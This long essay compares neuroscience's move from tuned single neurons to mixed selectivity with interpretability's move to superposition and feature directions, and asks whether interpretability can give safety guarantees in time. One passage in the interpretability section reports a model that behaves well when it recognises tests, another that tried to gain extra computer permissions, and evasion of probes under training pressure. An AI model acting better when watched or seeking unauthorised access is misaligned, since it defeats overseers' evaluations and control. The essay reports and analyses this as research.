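If w is 1, each neuron responds to one stimulus. If w is 0.5, both neurons respond to the average, and no decoder can separate the stimuli. For independent noise of variance σ², the best unbiased estimate of s₁ has a variance of

σ² [w² + (1 − w)²] / (2w − 1)²

This is σ² when w is 1, about 1.9σ² when w is 0.8, and 13σ² when w is 0.6.

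Orhan and Ma found the same problem in simulated populations of thousands of neurons with realistic tuning curves. Going from no mixing to equal mixing did more harm than halving the neurons' responses or doubling their noise relative to the response. The harm was greatest for similar stimuli and grew with the number of stimuli. They suggest that this is one reason attention works largely by selecting a stimulus, which reduces mixing, and that it may also be one reason people do worse when they keep more items in mind.

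One nonlinear mixing rule, based on recordings, was also very harmful for some settings. Mixing did harm when a change in one stimulus altered the population's activity in much the same way as a change in the other. The x + y and x − y neurons avoid this because changes in x and y move their activity in directions at right angles to each other. If both neurons are scaled down so that they are no more sensitive overall than a pair of pure neurons, they allow estimates of x and y as accurate as the pure pair does. But this arrangement needs a negative weight, which weighted averaging does not allow. When Orhan and Ma allowed negative weights, even random mixing worked very well in large populations.

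Mixing can make individual stimuli harder to estimate and still help classification, because the two tasks need different information. In the two-neuron model, r₁ + r₂ always equals s₁ + s₂ plus the same amount of noise, whatever the value of w. An animal that needs only the total therefore loses nothing, even when the separate stimuli are impossible to recover. Likewise, a mouse deciding whether a fruit matches a smell needs matches and mismatches to be far apart in activity space, but does not need a precise estimate of either stimulus. The two findings also involve different kinds of mixing. Averaging by similar neurons adds no interaction term and makes the stimuli hard to tell apart, whereas diverse nonlinear mixing adds new dimensions.

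Superposition, like averaging, is vulnerable to interference, but sparse features seldom interfere because they are rarely active at the same time. In Orhan and Ma's model, both stimuli are present on every trial, so they always interfere.

### Inherited or rediscovered?

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers draw much of their theory from the same earlier work, so their agreement is weaker evidence for their shared view than it would be if they had reached it separately.

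Research on mixed selectivity took its central argument from artificial networks. The case for mixing goes back to Rosenblatt's perceptron, whose middle layer combined its inputs at random. Tye and colleagues trace the same idea through later machine-learning methods, including support vector machines, which can separate data by implicitly mapping it into a space with more dimensions. Some of the same team first clearly connected nonlinear mixed selectivity to dimensionality while studying artificial memory networks.

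A second precursor is the distributed representation, a pattern across many units, which Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and others developed in the 1980s. Coarse coding is one example. In 1990, Paul Smolensky used the word "superposition" for representing several things together by adding their patterns. Klindt and colleagues note that the recent use of the word also requires the patterns to overlap.

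The main tool for finding features in a network's activations, the sparse autoencoder, uses an idea from vision research. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed sparse coding, which represents each image as a sum of a few patterns from a learned dictionary. When they trained the dictionary on photographs of natural scenes, it came to contain small oriented edges much like those that V1 simple cells prefer. Researchers had also applied sparse coding to language earlier. In 2018, Arora and colleagues showed that the vector for a word with several meanings is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors for those meanings, and they used sparse coding to recover them.

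On balance, interpretability researchers discovered polysemantic neurons largely independently, though they inherited most of their explanations and methods. They could see that one unit responded to both cats and cars without a theory from neuroscience, and their data came from an image classifier, not from recordings of a monkey's prefrontal cortex. The earliest description of such units in machine learning that *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* could find dates from 2016, three years after the monkey analysis.

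Finding mixed responses in both brains and artificial networks is weaker evidence of a shared principle than one might expect. Tye and colleagues point out that a unit that sums inputs carrying different signals will almost unavoidably have mixed selectivity. Artificial neurons sum their inputs by design and real neurons do something similar, so mixed responses are roughly what we should expect in both. Neurons that respond to only one variable are harder to explain. Superposition is a more specific claim than mixed selectivity, so evidence for it in the brain would help us much more in judging whether the two kinds of network share a principle.

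### Looking for superposition in the brain

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for such evidence in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They found candidate directions in activity space by clustering activity patterns, then scored each direction by how similar its five most activating images were, measured automatically. In an early, 256-neuron layer of an image classifier, these directions scored higher than the neurons did. The advantage was largest when they measured similarity by colour and smaller when they measured it by object category. Their conclusions largely held when they applied the method to three sets of recordings of the brain's responses to images.

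This is reasonable evidence that single neurons are not always the most interpretable axes, but weak evidence for superposition. Features at right angles to each other but rotated away from the neurons' axes, such as x + y and x − y, would give the same result. The team also extracted 512 directions from the artificial network, twice its number of neurons, and these scored about as well. That fits superposition better, although two nearby clusters may represent a single feature. The method also favours directions through clusters of similar images, and the study of BERT found that clustering can make even random directions look meaningful.

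A further problem is that brain recordings include only a small sample of the neurons. Suppose an electrode picks up the x + y neuron and misses the x − y neuron. The recording contains two variables in one dimension and looks like superposition, although the two neurons together keep the variables separate. To show superposition in a brain area, researchers would need to estimate how many features and dimensions the whole area has.

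A sparse description can also be easier to understand without being a better description of the brain. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues that compared sparse word vectors with ordinary compressed ones. Precision in an odd-word-out test was 92 per cent with the sparse vectors and 46 per cent with the ordinary ones, but both predicted brain scans about equally well. Klindt's team suggests that the brain may use fairly clean axes in some areas and distributed codes in others, which would be hard to establish from interpretability scores alone.

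If superposition does occur in brains, it could distort comparisons between them and artificial networks. Researchers often make such comparisons by showing both systems the same images and checking whether the images that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. Rotating the activity patterns does not affect this test, but changing the overlaps between features does. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculated how large the effect could be. If two systems represent the same n features in m neurons each, with independent random weights, the expected similarity is roughly

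m / (m + n)

With 1,000 features in 100 neurons, two systems with identical features score about 0.09 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In simulations, less compressed pairs that shared only some of their features could score higher than more compressed pairs that shared all of them.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that random weights are an extreme case. Factors other than compression also lower the score, since the formula gives only one half even when there are as many neurons as features. Networks with similar designs and training may arrange their features in similar ways and lose less similarity. When the team first estimated the features with sparse autoencoders, similarity rose both in the simulations and between pretrained image models. The result for the image models is consistent with superposition but doesn't prove it.

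The tests did not include brain recordings. David Klindt co-wrote this paper, the 2023 study and the 2025 synthesis, so the case for superposition in the brain still rests heavily on one group of collaborators. The warning about similarity scores is useful even if that case fails, because it follows from the mathematics of overlapping directions. A low score between a brain area and a language model could mean that they represent different things, or the same things along directions that overlap differently.

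## When a conceptual correction strengthens a field

A conceptual correction changes the units or terms a field uses to explain its data, but not the data themselves. Neuroscientists used to label a prefrontal cell by the object that evoked its strongest response. When they instead began to describe how the cell's response to that object depends on the task, they did not retract any recordings.

An idea can also lose support in other ways. If other teams had shown photographs of celebrities to patients and found no selective cells, the 2005 report of concept cells would have failed to replicate, and its data would be in doubt. An experiment can also refute a definite prediction, as in 1887, when Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light, and did not find the expected effect. Other ideas go out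 of fashion, and people stop using them even though nobody has shown what is wrong with them or what works better.

The grandmother cell idea is hard to classify. The human recordings are evidence against the strict version, in which each cell represents only one thing, but they don't rule it out, and most neuroscientists had lost interest in the idea anyway.

### Was the grandmother cell a failure?

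Barwich argues that it was, in roughly these steps:

1. The grandmother cell was a placeholder. It gathered three findings under one name: neurons are selective, neurons with similar preferences tend to sit together, and signals converge on more specialised cells at later stages of processing.
2. A placeholder is legitimate if experiments eventually tie it to a mechanism, as they did for the receptors on the surface of cells.
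3. Nobody managed this for the grandmother cell. It was unclear whether the cell should respond to grandmother's voice or perfume as well as her face, or how it would recognise someone after decades apart.
4. No experiment disproved the idea. It faded as neuroscientists took up other explanations, mainly sparse coding.
5. Keeping such an idea alive draws attention away from the alternatives. Treating it as a failure makes researchers spell out its assumptions and ask what else could explain the same recordings.

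Barwich most wants to expose the assumption that recognition runs in one direction, from edges to shapes to people. Some recordings fit this assumption badly. When patients saw an ambiguous blend of Bill Clinton's and George Bush's faces, the cells' responses matched the man the patients reported seeing. Cells can also come to link a name with a face because the two appeared close together in time. Barwich thinks the better question is how the brain learns which things belong together.

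The claim that the grandmother cell idea held neuroscience back is the weakest part of the argument. It depends on what neuroscientists would have discovered sooner without the idea, and its main support is that some alternatives were already available in the 1970s. The idea also did some good. Gross thought that reading about Konorski's gnostic units had probably primed the team that found the first face cells. Barwich can discount this only by treating gnostic units as a separate concept, but Gross considered them virtually identical to grandmother cells.

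Asim Roy reviewed the article before publication and thought its case against grandmother cells was "deeply flawed". Roy endorsed it anyway, explaining in a mailing-list post, *Grandmother cells a failed concept?*, that science needs alternative viewpoints in print. In the published reply, Roy argues that the idea succeeded. Concept cells are selective, abstract and meaningful, and they respond to a complex thing whether the patient sees it or reads its name. Grandmother cells were supposed to have the same properties, so Roy concludes that concept cells are grandmother cells. Roy also rejects the contrast with learned associations, because a cell that responds to both a face and a voice must have learned the connection.

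Roy seems to be right about learning. But the list of shared properties leaves out exclusivity, the main point in dispute. A cell that responds to fifty people and places can have every property on the list without being a grandmother cell in Gross's or Bowers's sense. Barwich accuses Roy of adjusting the definition until it fits the evidence, which is fair where Roy counts cells that respond to whole categories, such as houses, as grandmother cells.

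Roy also cites an estimate that 40 per cent of cells in the medial temporal lobe are abstract. In the 2005 recordings, a similar share of the responsive units were invariant (51 of 132), but these were only about 5 per cent of all 993 units recorded.

If Roy is nevertheless right, neuroscientists dropped a correct idea, perhaps partly because it had a silly name, and "sparse coding" is to some extent a new label for cells that Konorski and Barlow had predicted. That would not change the recordings or most of the evidence for mixed selectivity, which comes from other parts of the brain. But it would show that a field can abandon a concept that isn't wrong, so counting who still uses the old term is not enough to judge a correction.

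### When to retire a concept

Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, compare concepts to tools, which may suit one job and not another. The job may be to describe, classify, explain or predict. A new concept succeeds if it is anchored in a property that matters for the field's goal and is open-ended, so that other researchers can apply it in new settings. To anchor a concept, researchers must make it measurable, show that the measurement matters outside the experiment, and check that their instruments are precise enough to pick out the property.

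A concept can be open-ended without having an anchor. The default mode network is a group of brain regions that become less active when people work on a task, and whose activity rises and falls together at rest. Researchers have studied it in many tasks and disorders, so the concept is open-ended. But the brain's "default mode" was originally defined as a balance between blood flow and oxygen use, which holds across the whole brain. That definition neither singles out the network nor explains what the network contributes to thinking. Haueis and Margulies think the vague name was useful for a while because it left room for several hypotheses, but that the concept eventually needed an anchor. Researchers should likewise tolerate some vagueness in "mixed selectivity" for now, but they will eventually need to anchor it too.

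The test of an old concept is whether it keeps failing at its central goal even as methods improve. A gap in the evidence is not enough to show this, since later work may fill it.

Their example is the cortical column. In the 1950s, Vernon Mountcastle recorded from the part of the cat's cortex that processes touch, and found vertical bands of neurons with similar responses. He and others hoped that such columns were the building blocks of the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex in mammals. Each column would be a separate unit, and all would perform the same computation. Haueis and Margulies describe three problems that have persisted over seven decades of research:

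- **Boundaries.** Responses change abruptly about every half a millimetre, but stained tissue shows no matching borders. Mountcastle later proposed much narrower "minicolumns". Better methods then showed that 90 per cent of the synapses connect with neurons more than 100 micrometres away.
- **Responses.** The auditory cortex contains maps of sound features, but these often occupy only some of its layers, whereas a column should run through all of them.
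- **Species.** Rats and squirrels have cells that are highly selective for orientation, but no orientation columns. About 30 per cent of the squirrel monkeys examined had no ocular dominance columns, the bands of V1 cells that favour one eye.

Together these problems make it very unlikely that columns are a universal building block. The recordings are still valid, and the term remains useful for other purposes, such as checking new brain imaging methods.

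What should replace the column depends on whether the cortex's common building block was worth looking for. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams gave up the search and would describe the circuits of each area separately. Nuno da Costa and Kevan Martin continued it with the "canonical microcircuit", a pattern of connections between types of neuron that is supposed to repeat across the cortex without sharp borders. This is more than a new label because it avoids the column's problems with boundaries and responses, though nobody yet knows whether all mammals share the pattern.

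Haueis had already argued in 2021 that the concept of the column should be abandoned, so the criteria and the case that illustrates them are not independent. Researchers can also disagree about which goal is central. Haueis and Margulies count the move from grandmother cells to sparse coding as progress, but they rely on Barwich for that judgment, so their agreement adds little to the dispute with Roy.

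### Testing neuroscience's correction

These arguments suggest four tests of a conceptual correction:

- Do the old data survive?
- Does the new concept explain why the old one worked where it did?
- Does it predict something new?
- Can it fail?

A failed replication does not pass the test about data. A change of fashion does not explain why the old idea seemed to work. Asking for new predictions is a stricter version of asking for open-endedness. Asking whether the concept can fail guards against definitions loose enough to fit any result.

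By these tests, the move from tuned neurons to populations and mixed selectivity has strengthened neuroscience, although the broadest version of the new idea is hard to refute.

The old data are mostly still valid. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed recordings that two of them had made for earlier work and found that the dimensionality of the activity fell when the monkeys made mistakes. Such a reanalysis requires sound original measurements.

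Findings about tuned cells have held up too. Single electrodes tend to pick up neurons that fire a lot and respond strongly to pictures, so early studies might have exaggerated how common tuning is in V1. Such recordings gave an estimate that about 75 per cent of neurons in the upper and middle layers are fairly sharply tuned to orientation. *A method to estimate the number of neurons supporting visual orientation discrimination* (2017) compares this estimate with data from implanted electrode arrays, which do not have this bias. The proportion from the arrays was consistent with the estimate in the upper layers.

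The published summaries of old data are less trustworthy than the recordings. According to Vaccari and colleagues, many past studies of the parietal cortex presented the rare pure cells as representative because those cells had something like a receptive field. *Revisiting Persistent Neuronal Activity During Covert Spatial Attention* (2021) describes a similar habit in research on the prefrontal cortex, where studies often averaged the activity of neurons selected in advance. Such an average may be correct for the selected cells but miss most of what the individual neurons do. If a laboratory kept data only from clearly tuned cells, reanalysis cannot recover the rest.

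Mixed selectivity also explains why researchers found so many clean tuning curves. If an experimenter varies the stimulus but never the context, a strongly mixed cell looks exactly like a pure one. In the earlier example, a cell responds to a stimulus in one context but not in the other. A laboratory that always used the first context would report a tuned cell, and one that always used the second would report an untuned cell. Both would be right about their own experiment, and both results would replicate.

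This explanation works less well for concept cells. Vaccari and colleagues suggest that a population with random mixtures will occasionally contain a highly selective neuron, and give the Jennifer Aniston cell as an example. But when Rey's and Bausch's teams varied the context, most of the concept cells they recorded did not change their responses significantly. If these cells were mixed neurons that looked purely selective by chance, many more of them should have changed. The old concept may be the better one in that part of the brain.

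The link to errors is the best example of a new prediction, because a catalogue of tuning curves would have given nobody a reason to look for it. Evidence from a reanalysis is weaker than evidence from a new experiment, since researchers can adjust their methods until old data fit. Kira and colleagues strengthened the case a decade later by finding a related effect in mice, using a task that required combining two cues. The mice seemed engaged on the trials they got wrong and completed them with similar timing, so a general lapse of attention is a less likely explanation than it was for the monkeys.

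### Can mixed selectivity fail?

Researchers can easily end up using "mixed" for whatever they do not understand. Vaccari and colleagues warn that some apparently pure neurons may be mixed neurons that nobody has tested with enough variables. This caution is sensible for any one cell, but as a general defence it would make the claim that all neurons are mixed impossible to refute, because one could always propose another variable.

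The label also depends on which variables the experimenter chooses, so Vaccari and colleagues conclude that the field still needs formal definitions of "feature" and "variable".

In freely moving animals, a neuron can also seem to have mixed selectivity because different behaviours occur together. If a neuron fires only when a mouse runs, and the mouse runs mostly along the walls, the neuron will seem to respond to both running and walls. A researcher can check this by comparing the neuron's activity near the walls and in the centre while the mouse is running. If the activity is the same in both places, the apparent response to walls was spurious.

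Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026), in *INTENSE*, automated this kind of check for 17 behavioural variables and applied it to the hippocampus of 16 freely exploring mice. About 26 per cent of the recorded neurons were selective for at least one variable, and 19 per cent of those initially appeared selective for two or more. After the team accounted for correlations between the variables, a large fraction of the apparently mixed cases turned out not to be mixed. Some of this reclassification came from rules the team had fixed in advance, so the result depends partly on judgement. For example, because freezing is a form of rest, a cell that responds to both counts as selective for only one. The result doesn't undermine the monkey experiment, in which the experimenters controlled the objects and the task, but it shows that an individual claim of mixing can be wrong and that researchers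 can detect the error.

More specific theories of mixing can also fail. *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search* (2024) describes several with different predictions. If mixing has no categories, neurons should respond to arbitrary and varied combinations. If neurons encode decision variables, they should track quantities such as the expected value of an action. Other theories predict that neurons change roles when the context changes, or that some circuits encode only the variables needed for one common computation.

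Studies disagree about whether neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex specialise. Onken and colleagues found distinct groups of neurons there, while *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (2020) reports the opposite. If cells specialised, a given variable should strongly affect a few neurons and barely affect the rest. Instead, the effects followed a distribution not significantly different from a bell curve, as one would expect if each neuron received its mixture of variables at random. Either team could have obtained the other's result, so the theories are at least testable.

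Onken and colleagues also point out that whether neurons are mixed and whether they fall into categories are separate questions. If every neuron in an area responded to the same weighted sum of two variables, each cell would be mixed, but the population would form a single category. Showing that individual cells are mixed therefore does not establish the more interesting claim about how diverse their responses are.

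### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

A field can improve its concepts and still be far from understanding its subject. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers with hammer damage. She selects those with display problems, finds that their damage overlaps at the video card, and concludes that the card is necessary for the display. Her conclusion is true, but it does not explain how a computer works.

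Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a real version of this thought experiment. They used an exact simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers such as the Apple I, as it started up three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record all 3,510 transistors without error and disable any of them. They also knew what a good answer would look like, because electrical engineering students learn how each part of the chip works as it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers to circuits that add or otherwise change them.

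When the team disabled transistors one at a time, the loss of any one of 1,560 stopped all three games from starting, and the loss of any one of another 186 stopped only one game. Transistors carry out simple operations that aren't specific to any game, so it would be misleading to call some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Tuning curves were misleading too. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although none of the examples the team displayed was directly involved in setting brightness.

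The team then analysed all the transistors together, using a standard method that describes their activity as a combination of a few shared patterns. Some patterns closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These signals are real parts of how the chip works, so the population method did better than the tuning curves. But it did not reveal how the chip adds two numbers or follows an instruction. Jonas and Kording could recognise the patterns only because they had 25 known signals to compare them with. They also chose to extract six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, so researchers who move from single neurons to populations can evidently still select what is easy to interpret.

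The experiment gives reason for doubt but is not a refutation. A brain's neurons have far more inputs than a microprocessor's transistors, and a good deal of redundancy. The team recorded only the start of each game, and their population method could find only linear combinations. They also didn't test for nonlinear mixed selectivity or measure how many distinctions a readout could make. Still, their results undermine the hope that recording more neurons and analysing them together will be enough.

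Mixed selectivity describes many cortical neurons better than single labels do, and it has led to new findings about errors. Its account of mechanism is less complete. A threshold could let a cell combine two inputs, and a linear readout could let another cell use the result, but researchers have not yet shown that a particular readout in the brain depends on the mixing. Barwich's complaint that the grandmother cell lacked a mechanism therefore partly applies to its successors.

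Jonas and Kording suggest that experiments would be more informative if they isolated a single computation and if researchers knew from theory what to look for. For example, they would have had no reason to search for an adder if they hadn't known that the chip contained them. The maze used by Kira and colleagues comes closer to this than most tasks, because the correct turn is the exclusive or of two cues, the same operation a one-bit adder uses to work out the last digit of a sum.

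## The argument from neuroscience to interpretability

The charitable reading of interpretability's history is an argument by analogy:

1. Neuroscience became stronger when researchers changed their unit from the tuned neuron to the population.
2. The change from neurons to feature directions is a correction of the same kind.
3. The conditions that made neuroscience's correction fruitful also hold in interpretability research.
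4. So interpretability's corrections are signs of a maturing field.

The first premise is reasonably secure. The second is partly true, although an essay from October 2026 challenges it directly. The third is true if it refers to the conditions for learning how networks work, but mostly false if it refers to the conditions for making AI systems safe in time. Even if all three were true, a single success story would not be enough to support the conclusion.

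### Two kinds of correction

Neuroscientists have had to correct their statistics as well as their concepts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. A scan covers thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 50,000 volumes has a one in a thousand chance of a false positive, about 50 will seem to respond by chance.

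When neuroscientists fix an error like this, some of their findings disappear, whereas the move to population codes left the recordings intact.

Méloux and colleagues think that interpretability has false findings like neuroscience's dead salmon. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal experiments can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers deserve credit for catching these errors, but the findings they discard were never real. The second premise therefore applies, at best, to the change in interpretability's unit of analysis, and not to all of the field's corrections.

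Old data on single neurons still hold after the change in the unit of analysis. Anyone who runs InceptionV1 again will find that its well-known neuron still responds to cats and cars. Many of the labels given to neurons have been less reliable, such as the BERT neuron labels that changed with the dataset.

Superposition may also explain why labelling neurons sometimes worked. In the toy models, important features that were always active got dimensions of their own. This could be why a network trained only on product reviews had one unit for sentiment. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it by counting that network's features.

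The new concept has led to some successful predictions. If a model's refusals depend on a single direction, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, and it does. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a more useful case. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's interpretability team compared the model's activations for two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8 per cent. Researchers would have been unlikely to think of this experiment from a list of neuron labels. It is still difficult to show that such an intervention changes behaviour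 only by removing the model's awareness of being tested.

Other predictions failed. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind expected classifiers built on a few sparse autoencoder latents to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Story So Far*, describes a stranger result from Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model. While the model was trying to gain extra permissions on the computer it was using, latents for security risks and unsafe code became active. Blocking them made the model more aggressive. Alexander's explanation is that the model had been using them in thoughts like "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it". The latents did affect behaviour, but the direction of the effect wasn't clear from their labels.

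A claim about one direction is easy to refute, but the general claim that networks represent features as directions is much harder to refute, because "feature" has no agreed definition and researchers can always blame a poor result on their tools. Leo Gao, in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, favours a demanding test. Researchers would explain in words when each feature is active, simulate the activations from those explanations alone, and substitute the simulated activations for the real ones. If the explanations are complete, the model should work as well as before. According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests devised so far, which shows that the field has standards its methods can fail.

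The change in interpretability's unit of analysis is a similar kind of correction to the one neuroscience made, though interpretability's results are less secure. Some of the resemblance comes from theory the two fields share, so that part doesn't count as independent support.

### Was the change of unit necessary?

Nick Cammarata, who helped discover some of the best-known polysemantic neurons, now believes the field misread them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay, returns to a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and the two researchers took this to mean that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of the right form.

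The essay attributes InceptionV1's confusing later layers to its architecture and to weak tools. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were interpretable in the original, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the new version. Neurons in smaller versions also responded to broader categories rather than to combinations of unrelated things. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network had several specialised neurons.

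For language models the figures are preliminary. In the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main job, and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. The comparable figure from the GPT-2 XL project, which Cammarata started, was 1.7 per cent. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to the way neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

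This is a serious challenge, and it is directed at work that made Cammarata's own reputation. But the essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one accepts as a single job. For example, "iy" plus "do it yourself" could be counted as one meaning or two. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, also has a commercial interest in whether the hypothesis is right. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it.

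Even if every hidden neuron in a network had a clear meaning, there could still be superposition elsewhere. The counting argument for Gemma 2 2B was about the residual stream, whose axes have no special role. The neurons could add their outputs to that stream along overlapping directions.

If Cammarata is right about most neurons, the individual neuron was a workable unit, and interpretability researchers gave it up because the first networks they studied were poor examples. The second premise would then fail, because the correction itself would have been the mistake. Roy makes a similar complaint about neuroscientists and the grandmother cell. Cammarata welcomes the result, because researchers can study networks directly instead of first training a second network to untangle them. A sceptic could answer that researchers who change their minds about their basic unit twice in six years do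 not yet know how to tell a good unit from a bad one.

### What interpretability researchers can do that neuroscientists can't

Working conditions in interpretability are better than in neuroscience in almost every respect. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) see the accessibility of the system as, in principle, the main difference between the fields. Interpretability researchers can read every weight and activation, repeat an experiment on exactly the same network, and increasingly have AI agents carry out the investigation.

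Exact interventions do not always give clear answers, however. Language models show self-repair, in which later parts of the network compensate for a part that researchers have removed. Suppose one component adds 5 points to the score of the correct answer and a later one adds 1. If researchers delete the first and the second then adds 4, the score falls only from 6 to 4, so the first component appears to contribute 2 points instead of 5. Nanda and colleagues list self-repair among the reasons a nearly complete account of a network still seems far away.

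Researchers can also build networks whose contents they know. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, one group trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers, who did not know the goal, practised finding it. The first group could then check their answers. Neuroscientists cannot give a monkey a known goal and ask a colleague to find it in the recordings, and this lack of a known answer is one of the worst problems in comparing the microprocessor experiment with the brain. However, a deliberately planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

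Another advantage is that researchers can change the model they study. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed the parts of the model that the task did not require. The remaining parts often corresponded to natural concepts and had connections that a person could follow.

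In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of an ordinary model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which had over 1,500 channels in total at 64 per head. Leo Gao reports that the sparse models need about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the team trained new models to be simple and did not explain an existing one. Neurons chosen at random from the whole sparse model are also much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits.

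The user jacob_drori, in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but found evidence that the circuits do not match what the model computes. Sparse models are also extremely expensive to train and run. When the team announced the work, they thought it unlikely that anyone would ever train a frontier model this way, and hoped instead for one fully interpretable model roughly as capable as GPT-3. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes the project as "a very ambitious bet".

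Better access doesn't remove the need for theory either. Vilas and colleagues warn that many interpretability studies find which part of a network affects a behaviour without explaining what that part does. For example, researchers located facts in the middle layers of a GPT model, but those locations turned out to be a poor guide to where to edit the facts. Neuroscientists likewise knew for a long time which brain circuits process speech, but understood them better only after theorists had proposed the steps of the computation.

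Another warning comes from neuroscientists who hoped to discover the brain's principles by mapping every connection. Vilas and colleagues cite the verdict that such projects "overpromised and underdelivered", partly because a given circuit rarely corresponds to a single function. Interpretability researchers already have the complete wiring diagram of every network they study, but that has not been enough for them to understand how the networks work.

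### Moving targets, guarantees and deadlines

The monkeys in the 2013 analysis had much the same kind of brain as those whose face cells Gross's team recorded in 1969, but the models that interpretability researchers study keep changing. Most of the detailed work on features concerned models such as GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed. The newer models write long chains of reasoning, use tools and work through many steps, and Nanda and colleagues note that most existing techniques do not work well on such behaviour.

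How much this matters depends on whether findings carry over from one model to another. Cammarata reports similar neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, which is encouraging. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a less encouraging case. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that the Chinchilla model used for a single task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components explained the model's performance less well. A circuit that no longer explains performance well after a change of format may well not carry over to a different model.

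Using a finding about a model can also make it false, a problem neuroscientists never had to worry about. Alexander gives the example of a developer who finds the direction for an unwanted concept and penalises the model during training for using it. If the concept still helps the model earn reward, training will tend to move it to another direction, where the original probe no longer detects it.

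A deeper difference is how much assurance each field needs. A neuroscientist who can explain 90 per cent of the cells in a brain area has done extraordinarily well, but someone who wants to guarantee that a model will never deceive its users has to worry about the rest. Cammarata's lowest estimate of the share not yet understood is 2 per cent, which would be 20,000 neurons in a network of a million. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that a short explanation has to leave out rare cases, and that the danger often lies in those cases.

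In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda did not "see a realistic world" in which interpretability provides the robust guarantees that some people want. Nanda still thought partial understanding was useful, recommended a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence, and praised simple probes as a boring technique that works. Gaining some confidence from each of several methods is a reasonable standard for reducing risk, but it is much lower than a proof of safety.

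Interpretability may also have less time than neuroscience had. Fifty-one years passed between Hubel and Wiesel's account of simple cells in 1962 and the monkey analysis of mixed selectivity in 2013. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an AI Futures Project forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Their main evidence is an estimate that Anthropic is already making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

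Before that update, the same group forecast later dates, and even its most bullish member gave only a 50 per cent chance of this happening before 2029. A forecast that moved so far in one update could move again. But interpretability researchers would be short of time even if the forecast were wrong by ten years.

Faster AI research could speed up interpretability, since agents can run experiments on neurons and circuits in parallel, but it would also produce new models more quickly. Whether this helps depends on which kind of research speeds up more, and on whether people can check the agents' explanations.

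The third premise therefore confuses understanding networks with guaranteeing that a particular model is safe before its developer releases it. Interpretability researchers have better conditions for understanding networks than neuroscientists ever had, but worse conditions for making that guarantee, and nothing in the history of neuroscience shows that a field can meet such a deadline.

### One success is not a success rate

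The argument uses neuroscience as its example because changing the unit of analysis worked there, so the example is almost no evidence of how often such changes succeed.

Suppose that either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of changes in the unit of analysis strengthen a field, and that both rates seem equally likely at first. If someone picks one case at random and it is a success, the higher rate becomes four times as likely as the lower one, because 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. But someone who searches for a success will find one under either rate, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

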